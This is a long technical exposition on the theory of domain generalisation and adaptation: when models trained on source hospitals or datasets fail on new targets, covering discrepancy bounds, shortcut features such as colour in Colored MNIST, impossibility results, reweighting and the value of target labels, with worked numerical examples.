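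Suppose half of the patients in the mixture are sick, and the model misclassifies 6% of the sick and 2% of the healthy, for an error of 4%. In the target population only 10% are sick, but the distribution of patients within each class is the same. The bound is 4% + 0.4 × 6% + 0.4 × 2% = 7.2%, while the true error is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%. The error falls from 4% because the class with the higher error rate is now rarer, but the bound uses the absolute value of each change in class frequency, so it rises even when the change reduces the error.

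Yeom and colleagues replace the Wasserstein distance in the second term with an upper bound that a training algorithm can reduce. It combines a training loss, a measure of spread and the diameter of the feature space. The diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the space, so no Wasserstein distance can exceed it, and the other two quantities are never negative. The upper bound therefore holds for any model, however poorly it aligns the sources, and doesn't show that reducing the training loss brings the target closer. The bound that uses the Wasserstein distance itself avoids this problem, but calculating that distance requires target data.

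### Why the team cannot know the distance to the hull

The team can estimate the source errors and ε from the source records, but those records don't determine γ. Records from the hospitals with mean scores of 0 and 4 are compatible with both a new hospital that is an equal mixture of the two, where the learned threshold has 3.0% error, and the one where the mean is 2 and the error is 19.1%. The team can't tell from the records which hospital will use its model. Albuquerque and colleagues accept that some assumption about the target is necessary, since any fixed predictor has a high risk on some population.

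The team could hold out each source in turn and measure its distance from the hull of the others. With five hospitals, this gives five distances. Using them to judge what to expect at a sixth hospital requires the further assumption that it differs from the five in roughly the way they differ from one another.

A bound can avoid ε and λ and still require target data. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves such a bound and argues that it is tighter than that of Albuquerque and colleagues. The bound weights each source error by T(x)/D_i(x), the ratio of the input's probability at the target to its probability at the source, and adds a term for differences between labelling rules. If the rules are the same and each source covers all the target's inputs, the added term vanishes and the weighted source error equals the target error.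 The bound is then exactly tight, but only because it restates the target error. Calculating the weights requires the target's distribution, and Zhang and colleagues treat the weights as constant when they design their training method.

### How little of the space the hull covers

The hull of k sources has at most k − 1 dimensions, because the k mixture weights must sum to 1. Populations can vary in many more ways. For example, if hospitals differ only in the shares of three age groups, each hospital corresponds to a point in a triangle. The hull of two sources is a line segment, which has no area, so a hospital with shares drawn from any smooth distribution over the triangle has zero probability of lying on it.

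Even with as many sources as groups, the hull usually covers little of the space of possible age mixes. Suppose each hospital's age-group shares, including the new one's, are drawn independently and uniformly from all possible combinations. With two age groups and two sources, the new hospital has a one-in-three chance of lying in the hull. The chance falls to 1/12 (about 8%) with three of each and to about 1.7% with four. Real hospitals resemble one another more than random points do, but their patients differ in far more than four ways. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and Yang, 2026) emphasises that the space of distributions over continuous inputs has infinitely many dimensions.

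The bound can remain strong for a target outside the hull, because the target's distance from the hull can be small, or even zero when measured by the discrepancy. Whether γ is positive for such a target depends on H, although Dayal and colleagues describe it as positive whenever the available sources cannot represent the target. For predictors of the form h(x) = w·x with slopes between 0 and 1, non-negative inputs and absolute loss, the discrepancy depends only on the mean input. If two sources have means of 0.2 and 0.8, then for any target with a mean between those values, some mixture of the sources has discrepancy 0 from it, whatever the rest of the target's distribution looks like. Threshold rules are sensitive to differences in the probability of any interval, so mixtures of two sources match far fewer targets.

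## Why can minimising source risk choose the wrong predictor outside the hull?

The bounds so far apply to any predictor, however the team chose it. In practice the team picks the predictor with the lowest error on its pooled source records. If the target lies outside the hull, that predictor can do badly there even when H contains one that would do well. More source records may not help, because the source data can fail to separate good candidates from bad ones, or can favour the bad ones.

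### Two labelling rules that fit the sources equally well

Suppose two labelling rules, f and g, agree on every input that occurs at the sources but disagree on every input in a region A, which contains a fraction m of the target's patients. Labels are "yes" or "no", so on each input in A any predictor matches one rule and contradicts the other. The predictor's target error if f is true and its target error if g is true therefore add up to at least m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more.

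No learning method avoids this problem, however many source records it uses, because the records have the same distribution whichever rule is true. The method therefore returns the same predictors with the same probabilities in both cases.

For example, suppose scores are uniform on [0, 1] at one source, where everyone is healthy, and uniform on [3, 4] at the other, where everyone is ill. Target scores are uniform on [1, 3]. Every threshold from 1 to 3 has zero source error. If the true threshold is 1, everyone at the target is ill, and if it is 3, everyone there is healthy. These two rules differ on the whole target, so m = 1, and any predictor is wrong for at least half the patients under at least one of these rules. The threshold 2 is wrong for half under both. If the team can also assume that the true threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, the expected error of the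 threshold 2 falls to 25%.

The classical bound for this example is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The joint error λ is 0 because H contains both rules, and the discrepancy is 1 because the thresholds 1 and 3 disagree on everyone at the target and on nobody at the sources. Reweighting the source records cannot reduce the discrepancy. Mansour and colleagues prove that if two predictors in H disagree on a region without source records, no weighting brings the discrepancy below that region's share of the target sample, which is 100% here.

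*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning can fail even when training can draw on infinitely many different inputs, if the candidate rules agree on all of them.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, build this limit into the learner's goal. They want diagnostic models from well-funded hospitals to work for rural patients who supply no data, and they assume nothing about how the two groups are related. They rule out every predictor whose error on any source exceeds a set level β. On any target, the learned model must do nearly as well as the worst remaining predictor. In the threshold example, the remaining predictors include every threshold from 1 to 3, and the worst of them may be wrong about everyone, so the guarantee is rightly empty.

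Even this goal can take about k·d examples for k sources and VC dimension d, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the permitted errors. Worst-source training needs only about d + k on the same scale. The difference probably arises because worst-source training may return a random mixture or a majority vote of predictors in H, which can behave unlike any survivor at the target. Dwork and colleagues show that about d + k examples are enough when every such majority vote also belongs to H and β is more than twice the error that some predictor in H achieves on every source. They also find that if survivors may fail at a fraction γ of the sources, the number of examples needed falls to about d/γ. With 100 sources and γ = 5%, this is a fifth of k·d, but the set of survivors is larger, so the worst of them may be worse.

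Training still returns one of the many predictors that fit, and sometimes it is a good one. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained an image generator on circles that varied in background, colour and size, using four of the eight combinations. The generator then drew the other four correctly. In a simplified version, small networks trained to return their input at four points also did so at four new ones. The researchers also trained networks that fitted the same four points but gave wrong outputs at the new ones, and these networks had larger weights. The paper therefore assumes that the true predictor is the simplest one that fits. This assumption may be reasonable for circles, but it would not help choose a threshold in the gap between 1 and 3, where every threshold is equally simple.

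### A shortcut that reverses at the target

Source records can also point clearly to the wrong predictor. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with Colored MNIST, a test based on a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured each image red or green so that the colour usually matched the resulting label in the training data and usually contradicted it in the test data.

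*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the test to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time at both sources and the target. Colour matches it 90% of the time at one source, 80% at the other and 10% at the target. The two features are independent given the label.

| Rule | First source | Second source | Average source error | Target error |
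|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 10% | 20% | 15% | 90% |
| Follow shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Minimising source risk selects the predictor that uses colour. Combining colour with shape does not lower the source error, because colour is right 65% of the time when the two disagree in the pooled records.

With more pooled data, minimising source risk is more likely to choose colour, the wrong predictor. Shape has about a 3% chance of looking better than colour by luck with 100 pooled records, and about a one in a hundred million chance with 1,000.

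Worst-source minimisation also chooses colour, because colour's highest source error is 20% and shape's is 25%. Colour has a lower error than shape on every mixture of the two sources, so no weighting of them would select shape.

The target is outside the hull because colour matches the label 10% of the time there, but between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture of the sources. It is an affine combination of the sources, with a weight of 8 on the second and −7 on the first. The mixture identity still holds with a negative weight, so the target error is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90% for the colour rule and 8 × 25% − 7 × 25% = 25% for the shape rule. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) calls mixtures "interpolation" and models extrapolation using affine combinations with a limit on the negative weights.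 The colour rule's unequal source errors are a warning sign here, and some training methods penalise such differences.

The problem is that the labelling rule differs between the pooled sources and the target. No inputs are missing, because all four combinations of shape and colour occur in every population. But an image with the shape of a high digit and the colour that usually goes with low digits has the label "high" 35% of the time in the pooled sources and 96% of the time at the target.

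For the classical bound, take H to be all the rules that use only these two features. The three terms are:

- The source risk of the colour rule is 0.15.
- The discrepancy is 0.375. Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the pooled inputs and 70% of the target's, and no other pair of rules gives a larger difference.
- The joint error λ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which the shape rule attains.

The sum is 1.025, so the bound is true but vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The largest term is λ. Since R_T(h) ≥ λ − R_S(h), any rule with 15% source error has an error of at least 35% on this target.

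In the original experiment, neural networks trained on the pooled images reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the target. Networks trained on the same images without colour reached 73.5% and 73.0%, so the data were sufficient for learning a rule that doesn't use colour. A rule based only on colour would score 85% and 10%, which suggests that the first networks relied mostly on colour. No rule can exceed 85% on new images from the sources, so the first networks probably reached 87.4% in training by also memorising some of the flipped labels.

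The result depends on which feature predicts the label better in the sources. Kamath and colleagues also consider a case where shape matches the label 90% of the time everywhere, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time at the two sources and 10% at the target. Minimising source risk then gives predicted labels that follow shape and are wrong only 10% of the time everywhere. But the scores behind these labels still depend partly on colour. Their squared loss is about 0.15 at the sources and 0.28 at the target, while scores based on shape alone have a loss of 0.18 everywhere.

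*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) constructs similar cases, in which a shortcut is wrong on at most a quarter of each source and at least three quarters of the target. It also considers the extreme case where the shortcut and the stable feature both match the label perfectly at the sources, but the shortcut is always wrong at the target. The two features then never disagree in training, so predicting from either one gives zero source error, and the argument about f and g applies again.

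### A class too simple for the true rule

Suppose the quantity to predict is y = x², H contains only straight lines, and the loss is the squared error. If source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the line that minimises source risk is x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 0.0056. If target inputs are uniform on [2, 3], the same line has an average squared error of about 17.3, more than 3,000 times the source error. At x = 2.5 it predicts 2.33, but the true value is 6.25.

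H contains the line 5x − 37/6, which has an error of only 0.0056 on the target interval [2, 3] but is far off on the source interval [0, 1]. For any line, the errors on the two intervals add up to at least 0.68. A team might notice the problem from the source data, because the true values lie above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle. Minimising source risk can't fit this pattern while H contains only lines.

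Minimising source risk can choose the wrong predictor even when the source covers the target's inputs. If source inputs are uniform on [0, 3], the line with the lowest source error is 3x − 1.5. Its error on [2, 3] is 0.45, which is 81 times the lowest a line can achieve there, because two thirds of the source records have inputs below 2 and pull the line away from the best fit above 2. Mansour and colleagues give a classification example in which a straight line separates the two classes perfectly at the target, but no line does so at the source, which has additional inputs.

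### When it succeeds outside the hull

Suppose the sources and the target share one non-random labelling rule, H contains it, and every input that occurs at the target also occurs at the sources. A predictor with zero source error then matches the rule on every source input, which includes every target input, so its target error is also zero even if the target isn't a mixture of the sources. In the Gaussian example, where the target was far from every mixture, enough source records would move the learned threshold from 1.5 to the true value of 2, and the target error would fall to zero.

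With limited data, the sources must also produce the target's inputs often enough. Suppose a kind of patient makes up one in 10,000 source records but a tenth of the target. A team with 10,000 records has a 37% chance of seeing no such patient, and may then mislabel a tenth of the target.

The colour example violates the assumption of a shared labelling rule. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this assumption is safest when people label the inputs by looking at them, as photo annotators do, and less safe when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result for a patient whose X-ray is the input. But radiologists who label X-rays by eye can still use different criteria at different hospitals.

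Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, define success as finding a predictor that is optimal in every domain. Being optimal on every source is then necessary but not sufficient. They prove that it becomes sufficient if the sources together cover every combination of the features that determine the label and the incidental ones. The colour example does not contradict this result, even though its sources cover all four combinations and the colour rule is optimal on both. Their model assumes that an incidental feature adds no information about the label once the determining features are known. Colour does add information, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose it to match the label after the random flips. Their definition of success is also demanding enough to exclude the shape rule, which is not optimal on either source but is the one a team would want if the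 colours might reverse.

Source data can identify the true rule without covering any of the target's inputs, provided H is small enough. If H is the set of quadratic functions, fitting x² exactly on [0, 1] determines the function everywhere, so the error on [2, 3] is zero.

With noisy data, small errors in the fit grow outside the range of the source inputs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show by how much. They assume that the labelling rule is shared and belongs to a class described by finitely many parameters. Maximum likelihood, which is source-risk minimisation with the log loss, then has an excess target risk of order

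Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of source records, Tr is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information an average source or target example gives about the parameters. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The result does not require the ratio T(x)/S(x) to be bounded.

For source inputs on [0, 1] and target inputs on [2, 3], the trace is 50 if H contains the lines and the true rule is a line, compared with 2 if the target were the same as the source. The team needs 25 times as many records to reach the same accuracy on [2, 3] as on [0, 1]. For quadratics, the traces are 3,171 and 3, so the team needs about 1,060 times as many. Even so, with 10,000 records and a noise variance of 0.01, the fitted quadratic would have an expected squared error of about 0.003 on [2, 3], compared with 17.3 for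 the line fitted to x².

### The exact condition

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, define a quantity that covers all these cases. The excess risk of a predictor is its risk minus the lowest risk in H on the same population. Their "weak modulus" is

δ(ε) = sup { excess target risk of h : h in H has excess source risk at most ε }.

If training brings the excess source risk down to ε, the excess target risk is at most δ(ε), and some predictor that fits the source equally well comes as close to this limit as one likes. Source-risk minimisation is therefore certain to approach the best target risk in H, whichever near-optimal predictor it returns, exactly when δ(ε) tends to 0 as ε does. In other words, predictors that are nearly optimal on the sources must also be nearly optimal on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe call the first step a tautology, but the definition makes it possible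 to compare the ways in which training fails:

| Example | Lowest excess target risk among source-risk minimisers | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from 1 to 3, true threshold 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape rule and colour rule | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lines fitted to x² | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Quadratics fitted to x² | 0 | 0 |

In the threshold example, the team could choose the right minimiser through luck or good information. With the colour rule and the line, the only minimiser is the wrong predictor, so the team would have to change the training objective or the class.

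Rosenfeld and colleagues also study source-risk minimisation in a repeated game. A learner meets a series of new populations, retrains after each one, and is judged by comparing its total loss with that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If the populations are mixtures of a fixed set, no method's worst-case guarantee improves on that of retraining on everything seen so far by more than a constant factor. The same holds for affine combinations with limited negative weights if noise is added to the retraining. But the guarantee covers total loss over many rounds, so the learner can still have a 90% error the first time the colours reverse.

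### A loose bound does not show failure

The classical bounds are upper limits on the target risk, so a large value does not mean that source-risk minimisation will fail. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example with thresholds. Source scores are uniform on [0, 2], target scores are uniform on [0, 1], and the true threshold is 0.5 in both. Every threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, so minimising source risk brings the target error towards zero as the source data grow. But the discrepancy is 0.5, because the thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on half the source and all of the target. For a predictor with 1% source error, the classical bound is 51%, while the target error is at most 2%.

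In that example, the ratio T(x)/S(x) never exceeds 2, so a bound based on the ratio would have worked. In another of their examples, bounds based on the ratio fail but the discrepancy works. The source inputs lie on one circle, the target inputs lie on a larger circle with the same centre, and H contains the straight lines through that centre. No input occurs in both populations, so the ratio is infinite. But any two of these lines disagree on the same fraction of each circle, which is 10% when the angle between them is 18 degrees. If the true rule is one of these lines, every predictor in H therefore has the same error on both circles.

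The target error can be much lower than the source error. Suppose target scores are uniform on [−1, 1], the true threshold is 0, and source scores on the same interval have density proportional to 1/√|x|, so they cluster around 0. A learned threshold of 0.01 misclassifies 5% of the source but only 0.5% of the target, because the source has far more patients near the threshold. The discrepancy is 0.25, so the classical bound on the target error is 30%, sixty times the true error. A distance that is symmetric in the two populations cannot reflect this difference. The weak modulus can, but it depends on the target as well as the sources, so we cannot tell from source records alone whether it is small.

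## Can data from the target restore the guarantee?

Outside the hull, the success of source-risk minimisation depends on the target, so the obvious remedy is to collect some data from the target. A new hospital can usually supply images long before confirmed diagnoses. Unlabelled images show which patients the hospital sees but not how it labels their images, which limits what any learning method can do with them.

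### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner with labelled source records and unlabelled target inputs. They consider three assumptions: the two input distributions are close (small discrepancy), some predictor in H does well on both populations (small joint error λ), and the labelling rule is the same in both (covariate shift).

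| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee learning? |
|---|---|
| Close inputs, good joint predictor | Yes |
| Close inputs, covariate shift | No |
| Good joint predictor, covariate shift | No |

The positive result follows from the classical bound. A learner that minimises source risk on enough source records has a source error of at most λ, so its target error is at most 2λ + disc(S,T), even if it sees no target inputs. If λ is 1% and the discrepancy is 2%, the target error is at most 4%.

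The negative results cover every learning method and all sample sizes. For close inputs and covariate shift, the construction works as follows, with H again the threshold rules "ill if the score is at least t":

1. Let scores be multiples of 0.001 up to 1. Source patients have the 500 odd multiples, all equally likely, and target patients have the 500 even ones. Any interval contains almost equally many of each, so the discrepancy is only 1/500, or 0.002.
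2. Every source patient is healthy. Consider two labelling rules for the whole range of scores. One calls everybody healthy, and the other calls the odd scores healthy and the even scores ill. Both agree with all the source labels, so covariate shift holds under either.
3. The learner's data are the same under both rules, which disagree on every target patient. As in the earlier argument about two labelling rules, the two possible target errors of any predictor therefore add up to 1.
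4. For at least one of the rules, the learner's target error is therefore 50% or more at least half the time.

The joint error λ is 0 if everybody is healthy and 0.998 if the people with even scores are ill, and the team can't determine from the data which is true.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that little would change if the source produced even scores with a tiny probability instead of never. The team could then learn the rule in principle, but it would have to wait for those rare records, and lowering the probability can make the wait as long as one likes.

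Unlabelled target data can fail to restore the guarantee even when covariate shift holds and a good joint predictor exists. In the earlier example, the source scores lie in [0, 1] and [3, 4], and unlabelled target scores from the gap between them do not show where in the gap the threshold lies.

The covariate-shift assumption cannot replace either of the other assumptions and adds nothing once both hold, so the paper concludes that it is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. But it matters when no kind of patient is much more common at the target than at the source, because the bound d_∞·R_S(h) relies on the source and target sharing a labelling rule.

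### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible inputs

Even that bound requires a predictor that does well on the source. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows what can happen when the team has a predictor class that is good for the target but not for the source. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full theorem.

The assumptions look extremely favourable. The labelling rule is shared, and every input is at least half as likely at the source as at the target. H contains only two predictors, "always ill" and "always healthy", and one of them makes no errors at the target. The discrepancy is 0 because the two predictors disagree on every input in both populations. A single labelled target record would reveal the right one. Without it, if the team wants an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and ε + δ is at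 most ¼, the number of labelled source records plus unlabelled target records must be at least

√(ln 2 · |X|) − 1,

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. If an input consists of 30 yes-or-no features, |X| is about 1.07 billion and the team needs at least 27,000 records. With 60 features it needs about 890 million.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. It splits the possible inputs at random into two equal halves, where every input in one half is ill and every input in the other is healthy. The source draws from all inputs, while the target draws from only one half. To find out which half, the team needs an input that occurs in both its labelled source records and its target records. Without such a match, the labels don't help identify the half. Matches are unlikely until the samples reach roughly the square root of |X|, just as 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday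 among 365 days.

This does not contradict the positive result in the table, because λ is ½ here. Whichever predictor is right at the target is wrong for half of the source.

Real labelling rules are rarely this erratic, since similar patients tend to have similar diagnoses. Urner proves a version for d features between 0 and 1 in which inputs with different labels must be at least 1/L apart. In this version, (L + 1)^d replaces the number of inputs |X|. For L = 9, the minimum is about 83,000 records with ten features and 8.3 billion with twenty. This kind of smoothness makes learning possible for infinitely many inputs, but does not by itself keep the number of records needed small.

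### What unlabelled data can buy

The requirement applies to the combined size of the two samples, and most of the records can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which a large unlabelled target sample reduces the number of labelled source records needed to the usual number for the VC dimension of H. In the example with 30 features, 100 labelled source records and about 32 million unlabelled target records give a 95% chance of at least one match. Unlabelled data are thus provably useful, but one diagnosis would provide the same information as the 32 million images.

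Unlabeled target data can also help when the final predictor must be simple, perhaps because doctors want to read it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) proposes first training any accurate predictor on the source, however complicated, and using it to label the target inputs. The simple model is then fitted to those labels.

In the earlier example with y = x² and source inputs on [0, 3], a flexible model trained on the source can learn the curve. A line fitted to its predictions on target inputs between 2 and 3 has an average squared error of about 0.0056 there, compared with 0.45 for the line that minimises source risk. The team can use the target inputs to find which part of the curve the line should follow, and the method works because the source covers that part.

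### Reweighting the source records

Another way to use target inputs is to give more weight to the source records that resemble them. Under covariate shift, with S(x) positive wherever T(x) is, the ideal weight for input x is T(x)/S(x). If ℓ(x) is the expected loss on x, then

Σ_x S(x)·[T(x)/S(x)]·ℓ(x) = Σ_x T(x)·ℓ(x),

so the weighted source risk equals the target risk. In the example with two age groups, the share of under-60s falls from 80% at the source to 50% at the target, and the weights are 0.625 for them and 2.5 for older patients. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 12% = 7%, which is the true target error.

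Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. If the records have weights q_i that sum to 1, Awasthi and colleagues suggest treating 1/Σq_i² as the effective sample size. In the age example, 10,000 source records have an effective sample size of 6,400.

The ratio T(x)/S(x) is easy to estimate for two age groups, but not for images. Urner notes that a good estimate of it at every input would solve the two-predictor problem above, so obtaining one must require at least as many records as solving that problem does. Her thesis proves that moderate samples are enough to estimate the ratio over a limited collection of simple regions, but the weights require more information than this.

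Mansour and colleagues choose the weights on the labelled source points that minimise the discrepancy from the unlabelled target sample, so they don't need to estimate the ratio. For 0-1 loss, this is a linear program that minimises δ, subject to the condition that the weighted share of source points and the share of target points differ by at most δ in every region where two predictors in H disagree. Regions that contain the same sample points give the same condition, so the number of conditions is finite.

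For threshold rules there is a much simpler algorithm. Sort all the scores, and give each labelled source score a weight equal to the fraction of target scores that lie between it and the next labelled score. The algorithm assumes that no target score lies below the lowest labelled one. Here is an example with five labelled source scores and ten target scores:

| Labelled source score | Target scores before the next labelled score | New weight |
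|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 0.2 | none | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 | 30% |

With equal weights of 20%, the scores up to 0.3 account for 60% of the source sample but 10% of the target sample, so the discrepancy is 0.5. The new weights reduce it to 0.3.

No other weights can do better, because three of the ten target scores lie in the gap between 0.3 and 0.6, and no weighting brings the discrepancy below the share of the target that falls in a disagreement region without labelled points. More source records will shrink gaps that are there by chance, but this gap will remain if the source never produces scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

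For some methods, a small discrepancy gives a strong guarantee. Suppose the team trains a support vector machine or another kernel method that adds a penalty of μ times the squared size of the predictor to the training loss. Suppose also that the true rule belongs to H and is the same in both populations. Mansour and colleagues compare the predictor from the reweighted source with the one that the same method would have produced from labelled target records. On every single patient, the losses of the two differ by at most

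κσ·√(disc/μ),

where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples for the training loss, κ limits the size of the kernel and σ limits how quickly the loss changes with the prediction. With κ = σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, a discrepancy of 0.001 allows a difference of 0.1, and a discrepancy of 0.1 allows a difference of 1.

### When reweighting makes things worse

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, although reweighting works well in one and fails badly in the other. In a version with round numbers, source scores are uniform on [0, 1], and source patients are ill if their score is between 0.7 and 0.9. Target scores are uniform on [0.9, 1]. No threshold matches the source rule exactly. The best one for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of patients who score above 0.9.

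Reweighting puts all the weight on source patients above 0.9. These patients are healthy, so the reweighted learner classifies everyone at the target as healthy, whereas plain source-risk minimisation classifies everyone there as ill.

| Target patients | Source-risk minimisation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| All healthy | 100% error | 0% error |
| All ill | 0% error | 100% error |

The discrepancy is 0.9 in both tasks, and λ is 0.2 if the target patients are healthy and 0.1 if they are ill, so the usual quantities barely change when the target labels are reversed.

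If all the target patients are ill, patients with the same score have different labels in the two populations, which violates covariate shift. The paper's general proof avoids this by again separating odd and even scores. Above 0.9, source patients get only odd multiples of 0.001 and target patients only even ones, so one rule can fit both populations.

The two tasks are not equally plausible, though. Source patients with scores of 0.951 and 0.953 are healthy, so only an unusual disease would make a target patient with a score of 0.952 ill. A team that believes covariate shift holds and expects similar patients to have similar labels has good reason to reweight. Those beliefs have to come from knowledge of the disease or the hospitals, because the data fit both tasks equally well. A label for one target patient would be enough to tell the two tasks apart.

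### Combining a few target labels with many source labels

Labelled records from the new hospital make it one of the sources, so it now lies in the hull. The difficulty is that there may be very few of them. Theorem 3 of Ben-David and colleagues, from the same paper as the classical bound, concerns a learner that minimises

α·(training error on target records) + (1 − α)·(training error on source records).

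Setting α = 1 ignores the source, and α = 0 ignores the target. Suppose there are m_T labelled target records and m_S source records, and H has VC dimension d. Without constants and logarithms, the theorem limits the excess target risk to

√( d·[α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S] ) + (1 − α)·A.

The square-root term is the sampling error. A is the total divergence between the populations, which consists of the discrepancy, an allowance for error in estimating it, and λ. Giving weight to the source reduces the sampling error but adds a penalty proportional to both that weight and A.

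We can find the point where this stops being worthwhile by starting at α = 1 and moving a little weight to the source. The sampling error falls at a rate of √(d/m_T) per unit of weight moved, and the other term rises at a rate of A. The whole expression is convex in α, so if the first step doesn't help, no larger one will. The source is therefore useless, according to the bound, once

m_T ≥ d/A².

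For d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 target labels. Above that, the bound is lowest when training uses only the target data, however many source records are available.

Below the threshold, the best α lies between the extremes. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source records it is 0.27, so each target record counts almost four times as much as a source record. Ben-David and colleagues' formula always gives the source some weight below the threshold, although very little if the sample is tiny. It therefore does not support their statement that a source sample may be too small to be worth using when target labels are scarce.

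The figure of 3,130 is unsuitable for planning a study because it omits the theorem's constants and logarithms. Including them raises the threshold to about 360,000, given a million labelled records in total and 95% confidence. The threshold still depends on d and A in the same way, so a source at half the distance remains useful up to four times as many target labels.

### The Amazon review experiment

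Ben-David and colleagues tested this trade-off on the product reviews from the earlier comparison of distances, again with clothing as the target. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and dropped those with three. Each product had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. Their linear classifiers used the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs.

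The researchers varied the source product, the number of target reviews and the number of source reviews, one at a time. For each setting, they trained classifiers with different values of α and compared the test error with an approximation of the bound that used the measured distance between products for A and left out λ.

The two sets of curves had similar shapes, generally falling and then rising as α increased. In every case, the α that minimised the approximate bound gave a low test error. More target reviews lowered the error and moved the best α towards 1.

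The values of the bound, like the distances, were useless as error estimates, and the paper says that the plotted bounds are "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error". The experiment supports using the formula to choose α, at least for one kind of text and one target product, but it offers no guarantee about the resulting classifier.

Awasthi and colleagues extend the analysis by giving every record its own weight. Their bound on the target risk adds three terms to the weighted training loss: the total weight on source records times the labelled discrepancy, a term for the complexity of H, and a sampling term that shrinks as the effective sample size grows. With 1,000 target records, 9,000 source records and half the total weight on each group, the effective sample size is 3,600, compared with 1,000 from the target records alone, but the bound also includes half the discrepancy.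 They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that some predictor in H does incur this added error, though training may not select that predictor.

### How much is a target label worth?

Theorem 3 can greatly understate the value of source data because A contains the discrepancy. In the earlier threshold example, with source scores on [0, 2] and target scores on [0, 1], d is 1 and A is 0.5. Following the formula would mean discarding the source data once there are four target labels, even though a million source labels would locate the true threshold almost exactly.

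In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe replace the discrepancy with a "transfer exponent" ρ. It is a number such that, for every h in H,

(excess target risk of h)^ρ ≤ C·(excess source risk of h)

for some constant C. If ρ = 1, as in the threshold example, the two risks shrink together. If ρ = 2 and C = 1, an excess of 1% at the source allows an excess of 10% at the target.

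They prove that, without any assumption about label noise, the best excess target risk that a method can guarantee is roughly the smaller of

√(d/m_T) and (d/m_S)^(1/(2ρ)).

Setting the two equal shows how many target labels would be as useful as a given number of source labels. For d = 100, a million source labels are as useful as about a million target labels if ρ = 1, 10,000 if ρ = 2 and 1,000 if ρ = 4. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) notes that source labels can even be more useful than target labels. This can happen, for instance, when the source has more patients near the decision threshold.

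A team usually doesn't know whether the source or the target sample is more informative. If it did, it could train on that sample alone and lose no more than a constant factor, because the guarantee is the smaller of two terms. The team can compare a model trained on each sample using held-out target records, but the comparison is only accurate to about 1/√m_T, or 5 percentage points for 400 records, which may be far coarser than the accuracy of a good source-trained model.

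Hanneke and Kpotufe solve this with a different rule, which keeps every predictor whose error on the target sample is not significantly worse than the best, then chooses the one with the lowest source error. If the source is informative, its data help choose between the many predictors that a small target sample can't separate. The first step guards against a misleading source by removing predictors that do significantly worse on the target sample, even if their source error is low. The rule achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, without requiring ρ to be known.

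The order of the two steps matters in the colour and shape example, where the colour rule has 15% error on the sources and 90% on the target. Choosing first by source error would eliminate the shape rule before the target labels were used, but choosing first by target error keeps it. Ten labelled target images are enough to separate these two rules, though a larger class of rules would need more. With ten, the colour rule does at least as well as the shape rule less than once in a thousand times.

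If the best predictor for the source isn't the best for the target, source data have a limit that no sample size removes. Hanneke and Kpotufe calculate it for linear predictions with d features, squared loss and noise variance σ² in *Help Me Help You*. Let ε₀ be the largest possible excess target risk of the source's best predictor. Then no method can guarantee an excess target risk much below

min{ dσ²/m_T, ε₀ },

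even with infinitely many source records. For d = 20, σ² = 1 and ε₀ = 0.01, the two terms are equal at 2,000 target labels. With far fewer, target labels cannot guarantee a substantial improvement on the source's best predictor. With far more, they can. Theorem 3 has a similar switching point, but this one depends on how wrong the source's best predictor is at the target and not on the discrepancy.

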